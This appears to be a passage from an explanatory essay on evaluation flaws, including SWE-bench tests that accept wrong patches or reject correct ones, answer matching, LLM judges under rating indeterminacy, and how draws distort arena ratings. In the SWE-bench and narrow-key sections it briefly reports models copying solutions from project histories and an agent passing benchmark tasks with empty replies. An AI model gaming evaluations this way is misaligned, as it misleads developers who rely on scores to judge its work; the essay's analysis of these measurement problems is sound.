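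The 59.4% covers only tasks that OpenAI picked because a model often failed them, so it isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500. The true share could be higher, since o3 may have passed some narrow tests by happening to write what they required. If all 82 were impossible to pass fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, barely above the best score at the time.

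OpenAI's other reason for no longer reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or solutions during training. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead.

### Wrong patches that pass

The original tests also accept many wrong patches. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for all 500 tasks in Verified. A language model first wrote extra tests for code that the reference patch affects. It then wrote "mutants", altered versions of the reference patch that still pass the original tests. Three models voted on whether each mutant behaved the same as the reference. The system loosened the new tests if they rejected an equivalent mutant, and added a test if they accepted a faulty one.

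Even with these precautions, some of the new tests were too narrow. When Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand, they found 53 with tests tied to the reference patch. In one of these, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display a certain kind of data. The reference patch fixed the crash and also cut the displayed text to 42 characters, so a new test required at most 42 characters, although nothing in the bug report called for that limit.

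Yu and colleagues revised or removed these requirements and then ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 leading systems. All of these patches had passed the original tests, but the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place, and all 30 systems changed rank.

The 53 revised tasks account for 501 of the rejections. Even without those tasks, whose revisions could be disputed, the strengthened tests reject 1,683 patches. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, Yu and colleagues classed 46 as using the wrong logic and 29 as incomplete fixes. These results are good evidence that false acceptance is common.

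The study started only from patches that had passed the original tests, so it can't show how many valid patches those tests had rejected. The figure of 53 out of 500, or 10.6%, is the share of tasks with a new test that was too narrow, not the share of valid patches that the new tests rejected. A test that is too narrow might reject one valid patch or nearly all of them. The automatic check for narrowness was also limited, because its mutants started from the reference patch. One "equivalent" mutant differed from that patch only by a missing comment. A test that accepts such a close copy may still reject a valid solution with a different design.

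*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports a higher figure, rejecting 26.8% of the patches that passed the tests in Verified. It counts a patch as wrong if any new test passes with the reference patch but fails with the model's. By that standard, a pytest fix that displayed 100 characters could count as wrong, so the figure may include valid alternatives. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) treat such a difference as a reason to look more closely, and decide whether the patch is correct by separately judging what the task required. They cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches had different code from the developer's, and some of those 45 changed a different part of the program.

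### Correct patches that fail

To measure false rejection, researchers have to look at patches that failed. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two AI models compare each task's instructions with its tests. The models flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of those in Pro for testing details that the instructions didn't state. Aggarwal and Hu then had one of the models loosen the tests for flagged tasks. Of 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, 61% passed the looser ones.

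Some of those patches may still be wrong, since loosening a test can let mistakes through. If they are all correct, each of the top 30 submissions should gain between 33 and 60 tasks, which would raise scores by up to 12 percentage points. Yu and colleagues' strengthened tests lowered scores by 14.6 points on average. Rejecting correct patches and accepting wrong ones may therefore roughly cancel out in a typical score, although the submissions in the two studies may differ. The rankings would still be unreliable, because a system that writes careful but unusual patches has correct ones rejected while less careful systems get credit for wrong ones.

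SWE-bench Pro has similar problems. One day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks. Many of the tests barely checked what the task required. One test required a program to answer "false" when checking whether 3 "is not one of" the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4, though the correct answer is "true".

Pro adds a list of requirements to each task, including details of the reference patch, to try to prevent false rejections. This makes narrow tests fairer, because a model that is told to name a function `get_annotation` can do so. But it also requires the model to follow choices made in the reference patch, and the audit found that the lists often went far beyond what the tests checked.

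OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. These totals include tasks whose tests are too weak as well as tasks whose tests are too strict, so they don't measure false rejection alone.

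### Checking tests against many patches

Running tests on many patches already known to be right or wrong directly measures how often the tests reject correct patches and accept incorrect ones. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches for 619 tasks. They use these patches to grade tests written by AI systems, because coding agents rely on their own tests to decide when a repair is finished.

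The table shows results for four of the systems. To recognize the reference patch, a set of tests must fail on the old code and pass on the reference. The last column gives the share of tasks on which the tests recognized the reference patch and correctly classified every other patch.

| System | Recognizes the reference | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | No errors on the task |
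|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 89% | 50% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% | 84% | 62% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68% | 86% | 67% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33% | 80% | 41% | 6.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the most wrong patches but turned away half of the correct ones. A developer who looked only at how many bad patches the tests caught would have picked it as the best test writer. (Its lead in the last column over the two Claude models is too small to be statistically significant.)

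The last column sets a very high standard, since an average task has about 133 patches to judge. If each verdict were independent and 99% reliable, only 26% of tasks would have no errors. The middle columns therefore better indicate how useful the tests would be in practice.

Lu and colleagues label a patch correct if it passes the benchmark's official tests, so any errors in those tests carry over to their labels. To limit this, they first removed tasks whose tests looked weak or tied to one solution. But the problem remains in one of their examples, a web server that has to accept several network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, which the report doesn't specify. Tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol ignored the order, so they accepted a patch labeled incorrect. Sol's tests also rejected a patch labeled correct because they required an error message when the setting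 was empty, which the report doesn't specify either.

### Required and incidental behavior

Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that benchmarks which keep a single reference patch should declare which of its behaviors are required and which are incidental. Applied to three of the tasks above, this might look as follows:

| Task | Required | Incidental |
|---|---|---|
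| Diagrams of programs | The diagram shows declared types | The name `get_annotation` |
| Crash in pytest | The data appears without a crash | The limit of 42 characters |
| Error message in Astropy | The message identifies the actual problem | The exact wording |

The declaration defines acceptable patches by their properties, so nobody has to list them all. Gorinova and colleagues would test a patch for those properties directly or compare it with several different implementations.

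Turning a required property into an automatic test is harder than stating it. For the Astropy task, Yu and colleagues' system loosened one of its own tests, replacing the check for an exact message with a check for the words "expected", "found" and "first column" and the names of the two columns involved. The new test would still reject a clear message such as "The first column must be 'time', but it is 'flux'". It would also accept a muddled message that contained all the right words.

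Some requirements are also hard to test. Gorinova and colleagues point out that a reviewer might reject a patch that passes every test because it duplicates existing code or ignores the project's conventions. A person could check for these problems with a rubric, but the grading would then depend partly on judgment.

### Multiple choice and free answers

Multiple-choice questions avoid rejecting correct answers by offering only one of them. For example, "Which of these is a color of the rainbow: red, brown, gray or black?" has one correct option. The other six colors of the rainbow would be correct answers to an open-ended version of the question, but a model can't choose them here.

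Multiple choice makes grading easy but changes the task from producing an answer to picking one. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test where guessing would score about 10%, and 83% on a version of TruthfulQA with two options. The wrong options evidently differ from the right ones in ways a model can learn. A model that sees the question might not use these clues, but a high score can't rule out that it did. The penalties for wrong choices discussed earlier don't remove the clues.

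Chandak and colleagues instead use what they call answer matching. The model sees only the question and answers freely, then a second model checks whether the reply means the same as the reference answer. This avoids rejecting a correct answer for its wording, such as "crimson is a shade of red" when the reference answer is "red is the color that crimson is a shade of". It doesn't help when two right answers have different meanings, such as "red" and "green" for the rainbow prompt.

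They therefore tested the method only on questions with one right answer, which took several steps to find:

1. From the 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, a language model selected about 5,500 that made sense without their options. This removed questions like "Which of the following is correct?"
2. The researchers drew 800 of these, balanced across subjects.
3. Two people rated each question on whether it was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had a unique answer. Different wordings of the same answer counted as one.
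4. Only questions that both people rated highly on both counts stayed in, which left 493.

They skipped the first two steps for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and kept 126 of them. On the remaining questions, recent language models agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Some models ranked differently than they did on multiple choice.

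These results support answer matching for questions with a unique answer, but screening for such questions removed many others. Even among the 800 that seemed to work without options, more than a third failed the screening. The losses were uneven, with far fewer questions left in law, history and psychology. A benchmark built this way would therefore test models less on subjects where several answers are often defensible.

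One remedy is to give the grader a list of correct answers, which Chandak and colleagues recommend where possible. Another is to check directly whether the answer meets the task's requirements. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, a program can look for a loop, whereas comparing the answer with a reference drawing could wrongly reject other correct drawings.

Translation researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. BLEU, the overlap measure mentioned earlier, dates from 2002 and can compare a translation with several human ones. If the only reference is "The meeting was postponed" and a system writes "They put off the meeting", only one of the system's four pairs of neighboring words, "the meeting", appears in the reference. If a second translator also wrote "They put off the meeting", all four pairs match. But the nonsensical "They put off was postponed" then matches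 on three pairs out of four. Extra references reduce false rejections, but a measure that only counts shared phrases can still give a high score to a bad mixture of good translations.

### Is a narrow key good enough?

Grading against a single accepted answer takes little effort and gives the same response the same grade every time. A model also can't raise its grade by writing persuasively.

Multiple choice saves less money than it seems to, because most of an evaluation's cost is running the models. Chandak and colleagues found that evaluating 17 models by answer matching cost no more than by multiple choice. The models wrote longer replies when they saw options, often solving the problem first and then going through the options one by one. Software tests are cheap to run too, but OpenAI needed at least six engineers per task to check that they were fair.

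Repeatability helps a developer tell whether a small change improved a model, but it doesn't correct bias. Model B in the first table would score 45 and wrongly come second every time. Answer matching is also fairly repeatable, since three different grading models produced nearly the same rankings.

The claim that narrow keys are hard to game is strongest for multiple choice. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the grader with vague replies or several answers at once, and they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores as a check. But a narrow key can still be gamed. Zhu and colleagues describe a customer service benchmark that includes impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, where the expected outcome is that nothing happens. An agent that returned empty replies therefore passed 38% of the tasks and beat an agent based on GPT-4o.

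In software, narrow tests give an extra advantage to models that have seen the reference patch. One task in Verified requires an `edit_only` parameter that the instructions don't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled the name from the project's published release notes while working on the task. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions directly from the projects' histories. A copied patch would pass fair tests too, but narrow tests also fail models that solved the problem another way without copying.

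A narrow key is good enough when the task has only one answer or the request states the exact form the answer must take. It can also be good enough for other tasks while models are weak, because its flaws could then account for only a smaller share of failures. A model that solves 30% of Verified fails 350 tasks, and the flaws OpenAI found could account for at most 82 of those failures. A model that solves 80% fails only 100 tasks, and the same flaws could account for most of them.

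## What do leaderboards and AI judges lose by forcing a choice?

When raters are forced to choose one answer, an arbitrary choice looks the same as a firm opinion. For example, a rater who must label an online comment "toxic" or "not toxic" may think either label is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It affects AI judges because developers usually test them against people's forced choices. Leaderboards have a similar problem when they rank models by votes for a winner.

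Indeterminacy concerns a single rater, while disagreement is between raters. In the earlier example, an American who knows "Cheesehead" only as a football nickname disagrees with a Dutch rater who knows it only as a slur, and both may be certain. A rater who knows both meanings may find either answer reasonable. Asking more people measures disagreement better, but it doesn't reveal indeterminacy if each person can give only one answer. To reveal it, the form has to let raters mark every option they find reasonable. The options a rater marks are called their response set.

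### Two comments with the same votes

Suppose many people rate two comments, and those who find both labels reasonable split evenly when they have to choose.

| | First comment | Second comment |
|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 40% | 55% |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 30% | 45% |
| Both are reasonable | 30% | 0% |
| Choose "toxic" when forced | 55% | 55% |
| Find "toxic" reasonable | 70% | 55% |

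When people are forced to choose, 55% label each comment "toxic" and 45% don't. A company that removes a comment when at least 60% of people find "toxic" reasonable should remove the first comment and keep the second, but it keeps both if it relies on forced choices. The error depends on the cutoff. At 50%, the company would remove both comments on either measure, and at 75% it would keep both.

The company might instead want to protect comments that most people could defend. It could keep a comment when at least half of people find "not toxic" reasonable. For the first comment 60% do, and for the second 45% do, so the company would keep the first and remove the second. This reverses the earlier decision, using the same response sets. The company can use response sets to identify doubtful comments, but it still has to decide what to do about them.

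The 55% for the first comment also depends on how people who find both labels reasonable choose between them. If they all gave the commenter the benefit of the doubt, only 40% of all raters would choose "toxic", and if they all preferred to be cautious, 70% would. Guerdan and colleagues show that when a form doesn't let raters choose both, infinitely many patterns of response sets can produce the same forced choices. Their model also allows for slips of attention, which can change a rater's response set before the rater picks from it.

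### How forced choices favor the wrong judge

Before using an AI judge, developers usually have several people rate each item in a test set, combine their ratings into one "gold" label, and check how often the judge agrees with it. This check can favor a judge that picks a label the way people do when they are unsure, even if it accepts different labels as reasonable. Suppose two judges rate the first comment many times.

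| | Finds "toxic" reasonable | Chooses "toxic" when forced |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 55% |
| Judge A | 70% | 40% |
| Judge B | 55% | 55% |

Judge A has the same response sets as people but always picks "not toxic" when a set contains both labels. Judge B's sets never contain both. Judge B matches people's forced choices exactly, and its usual label agrees with the gold label while judge A's doesn't. But if the company applies its 60% cutoff to the judges' response sets, judge A's sets lead to the right decision and judge B's lead to the wrong one.

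To see how often this happens, Guerdan and colleagues built 11 rating tasks from existing datasets, covering properties such as the relevance, fluency and factual consistency of a text. The published study compares nine commercial models as judges. An earlier version names eight, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Each judge rated every item ten times, under both forced-choice and response-set instructions.

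The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers had to simulate people's response sets. They did this with one number, h, which is the chance that someone who chose the negative label would also have found the positive one reasonable. With "toxic" as the positive label,

share who find "toxic" reasonable = share who chose "toxic" + h × share who chose "not toxic".

For the first comment, 45 of every 100 people chose "not toxic", and 15 of those 45 also found "toxic" reasonable. So h is one-third, and the formula gives 55% + 15% = 70%. For the second comment, h is zero. The researchers gave each task its own h and tried values across the wide range they had measured in the AI judges. For the fluency of summaries, h was about 0.1 for one judge and 0.53 for another.

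Guerdan and colleagues then picked the best judge according to each measure of agreement and tested it on two tasks, making the same filtering decisions as people and estimating how common a property was. They report that judges picked by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges picked using response sets.

On the fluency task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent, but GPT-3.5 Turbo came first on one forced-choice measure. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimate. This happened even with h set to zero for people, because the judges themselves often rated both labels reasonable. On toxicity, Guerdan's guide to the study's software reports that o3-mini was the best judge but came fourth under the standard method. The standard method doesn't always fail, since both approaches picked the same judge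 on one task about whether a sentence follows from another.

The 31% figure is a worst case and depends on simulated people. The experiments are good evidence that AI judges settle doubts in different ways, since the researchers measured this directly. But the experiments don't show how often real raters find both labels reasonable. If that is rare, a careful forced-choice measure may be enough, since the best one did nearly as well as response sets until h reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

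### Repairing the test

The simplest fix is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. The votes on the first comment then become 40% "toxic", 30% "not toxic" and 30% "maybe", and no information is lost. This gets unwieldy as the number of options grows, because three options can form seven response sets and a five-point scale can form 31.

When extra labels aren't enough, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets and comparing the share of people who find each option reasonable with the judge's share. The judge's error is the sum of the squared differences. Judge A's error on the first comment is zero. Judge B is 15 points too low on both labels, so its error is 0.15² + 0.15², or 0.045.

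A developer who already has a large set of forced choices doesn't need to start over. In the simulations, about 100 ratings collected both ways were enough to estimate h and pick judges almost as well as with complete response sets. A rough calculation suggests why so few can work. If 45 of the 100 raters choose "not toxic" and a third of them also find "toxic" reasonable, the standard error of h is about 0.07. An error of that size changes the estimated share who find "toxic" reasonable by only about 3 percentage points.

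But a single h for the whole task averages over the difference between the two comments. Across both comments, 15 of every 90 people who chose "not toxic" also found "toxic" reasonable, so h is one-sixth. The formula then gives 62.5% for each comment, and the company removes both. The repair corrects the average, which helps in comparing judges, but it can still be wrong for individual comments. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes raters settle doubts in similar ways, which may not be true.

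If even 100 new ratings can't be collected, the preprint recommends comparing the full distribution of votes instead of the majority label. It favors KL divergence measured from people's votes to the judge's, which heavily penalizes a judge that almost never gives a label many people chose. Guerdan's software guide instead recommends Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related symmetric measure, so the advice on which measure to use isn't settled.

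Response sets may also take more effort to collect. The guide suggests that marking both options could be easier than struggling to choose between yes and no, but that long lists of options could slow raters down. It also reports that response sets still ranked the judges reliably when raters were hasty and made errors. Careful ratings still matter for measuring how good a judge is in absolute terms.

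### What a draw does to a rating

Arenas replace the gold label with votes from users. In Chatbot Arena, the best-known example, a user sends a request to two anonymous models and votes for the better reply or declares a draw. Many such leaderboards use the Elo system from chess or something close to it. If model A meets model B, A's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)).

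A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After each vote, the system changes A's rating by a fixed step size times the difference between A's actual and expected scores, and changes B's by the same amount in the other direction.

Suppose A is rated 1300, B is rated 1200 and the step size is 10. A's expected score is 0.64, so A gains 3.6 points for a win and drops 6.4 for a loss. A draw moves 1.4 points from A to B, because it counts as 0.5, which is below A's expected score. Draws therefore bring unequal ratings closer together and leave equal ratings unchanged.

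The effect adds up. If A wins 40% of its battles against B, loses 20% and draws 40%, its average score is 0.6, and the ratings settle about 70 points apart. Without the draws, A wins two battles for each one it loses, and the gap is 120 points. Some systems give draws even more weight. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, describe how Chatbot Arena's version of the Bradley-Terry model treated each draw as a full win plus a full loss, which would make the gap 50 points. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, use the same shortcut to rank arguments. (The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models avoid it by giving ties a probability of their own.)

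Moving two models' ratings closer together after a draw makes sense if the draw means that the models are equally able. But a draw on a request to name a color of the rainbow mostly shows that the request was easy, since two models of very different ability will both answer it correctly.

Tang and colleagues tested this on three collections of real votes: 106,000 battles between text models, 24,000 between models with web search and 30,000 between models that can read images. Roughly 30% to 40% of the battles in each collection were draws. The researchers went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They did this once with all the votes and once without updating after draws. Both times, the system still had to predict the results of drawn battles, and it predicted a draw whenever the expected scores were close enough.

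| Rating system | Average relative gain in accuracy from ignoring draws |
|---|---|
| Elo | 3.0% |
| Bradley-Terry | 1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 0.5% |

These gains are small. With Bradley-Terry ratings, for example, accuracy on the web-search battles rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Still, throwing away a third of the votes should normally make predictions worse. When the researchers dropped the same number of votes at random, accuracy hardly changed, so using less data doesn't explain the improvement.

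They also had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 of the text requests from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest requests as on the others, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made little difference. Draws were only 4% to 11% less common in the tenth of battles with the widest gap.

That last result is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose Davidson's model describes the votes and equally strong models draw a third of the time. If one model is instead four times as strong as the other, a lead of about 240 Elo points, they will draw only about 14% less often. Draws could therefore carry some information about ability while being only faintly linked to the ratings. The study gives a good reason to stop treating a draw as proof of equality, but it doesn't show that draws contain no information about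 the models.

Draws also don't measure how many answers are acceptable. The most subjective requests, such as those for creative writing, probably have the most acceptable answers, yet they ended in draws less often than other requests. Tang and colleagues suggest that users react more strongly to creative work, but a user who votes for one goldfish poem may still be happy with the other.

### When both answers are bad

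A draw can also mean that both models failed. Tang and colleagues record only wins, losses and draws, and they don't explain how they counted votes that both answers were bad. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an earlier release from the arena that supplied their web-search votes, in which users had separate options for a tie between good answers and a tie between bad ones. In 5,103 battles with a single request and reply, 20.5% of votes were ordinary ties and 11.4% were for "both bad".

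Together these make 31.9%, within the range that Tang and colleagues give for draws, which suggests but doesn't prove that they merged the two kinds. If they did, more than a third of the draws on web search meant that neither answer was good enough. Easy requests would then explain only some of the draws, and hard requests could cause others. A rating system that treats both kinds alike changes the ratings by the same amount whether both models succeed or both fail.

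### AI judges rarely declare ties

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 judge the same battles. It called 4.25% of them ties, including those where both answers were poor, while people called 31.9% ties. Where people had picked a winner, GPT-4.1 agreed about 66% of the time and picked the other model about 32% of the time. These figures imply that it called a tie in only about 9% of the battles that people had called ties.

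The instructions explain part of this gap. GPT-4.1 had to declare a tie if both answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information, so two good answers with different facts didn't qualify. It also had no separate verdict for two bad answers. A broader definition of a tie might well produce more of them, and the result comes from one model from 2025. But the result fits the earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which two other models rarely called a pair of answers equally good.

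A judge that avoids ties has to pick a winner even when people consider two answers equally good. Suppose people compare two models and prefer each in 34% of battles, with ties in the other 32%. If an AI judge settles the ties by picking the longer answer 60% of the time, and one model always writes longer answers, that model wins 53% of the battles and leads by about 22 Elo points. If the judge always picks the longer answer, the lead grows to about 115 points, though people rate the models equally.

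Some AI judges break ties by position. The Collective Intelligence Project's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* found that AI judges comparing two equally good options chose the one labeled "Response B" about 60% to 69% of the time. Showing the answers in random order, as Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues did, keeps this bias from favoring either model, but the bias still adds noise. A developer can also ask the judge for a verdict in both orders and record a tie if the winner changes.

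Repeating the same question reveals ambiguity less well than varying the prompt. Ocampo and colleagues had 12 open models compare pairs of arguments three times each, with "tie" as an option, and the labels differed between runs in fewer than 7.75% of cases. A judge that always resolves ambiguity the same way will look certain. When CIP changed the wording of the instructions or the order of the categories, models changed their label for the same ambiguous item nearly every time. Consistency under one set of instructions is therefore poor evidence that only one label is reasonable.

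A judge's rate of agreement with people can also mislead. In the argument study, the best model matched 53% of people's labels, while always giving their most common label would have matched about 47%. One Mistral model, which tended to pick the second argument, matched 43%, compared with 36% for random guessing. But its verdicts were useless for ranking the arguments by quality, because the ranking built from them had a correlation of about −0.09 with the ranking built from people's verdicts.

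### A leaderboard of acceptable answers

A leaderboard could instead report how often each model's answers are acceptable. This can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a reliable model and a brilliant but erratic one answer the same 100 requests.

| Acceptable answers | Requests | Reliable model wins | Erratic model wins | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 78 | 10 | 50 | 18 |
| Only the reliable model's | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
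| Only the erratic model's | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 27 | 52 | 21 |

The erratic model wins nearly twice as many battles and leads by about 89 Elo points. But it fails on 20 requests, while the reliable model fails on 5. An arena rating doesn't show this difference in failures, because a narrow win between two good answers counts as much as a win over a useless one.

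Acceptance rates would also show progress that ratings can't. If every model improves by the same amount, the ratings stay the same because the differences between models haven't changed, but the acceptance rates would go up. A user could also see whether even the top model is good enough for a given purpose.

Existing votes aren't enough to calculate these rates. In the web-search battles, ordinary ties show that at least 20.5% of the answers were good, and votes for "both bad" show that at least 11.4% were not. The other 68% had a winner, but a win doesn't show whether either answer was acceptable. The acceptance rate could therefore be anywhere from 20.5% to 88.6%. Assuming that every winner was acceptable raises the lower limit only to about 55%, and some winners were probably just the better of two bad answers. To measure the rate, an arena would have to ask users about each answer separately.

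An acceptance rate doesn't measure how good answers are above the cutoff. The erratic model's 50 wins over acceptable answers would not count, though its users may care about them a great deal. Acceptance rates also become less useful as models improve. If two models succeed on 99.0% and 99.2% of requests, testing each on 1,000 requests gives a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points for the difference, twice the difference itself. Head-to-head votes could distinguish the models if users preferred one model's good answers to the other's.

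A model's score also depends on the mix of requests. A model that succeeds on 98% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones scores 94% if nine requests in ten are easy, and 79% if half are. Publishing separate rates for easy and hard requests would show this effect. The cutoff for counting an answer as acceptable should be published too, since requiring half of raters to accept an answer produces higher rates than requiring 90%.

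Checking answers against a list of facts might reduce the need for votes. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tested a method in which GPT-4.1 lists facts relevant to each request, about 12 on average, and marks as "vital" those that a good answer must contain. It then checks which facts each answer includes. The researchers used the totals to predict winners, but a leaderboard could instead pass any answer that contains all the vital facts.

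Such a list of facts can be too narrow, just as an answer key can. One user of the arena typed only "Potatoes". One model wrote about the history and nutritional value of potatoes, and the other about varieties and how to cook them. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues considered both replies relevant, but the first scored higher on the list of facts and the user preferred the second. If a reply had to include the vital facts from both topics to pass, both replies could fail.
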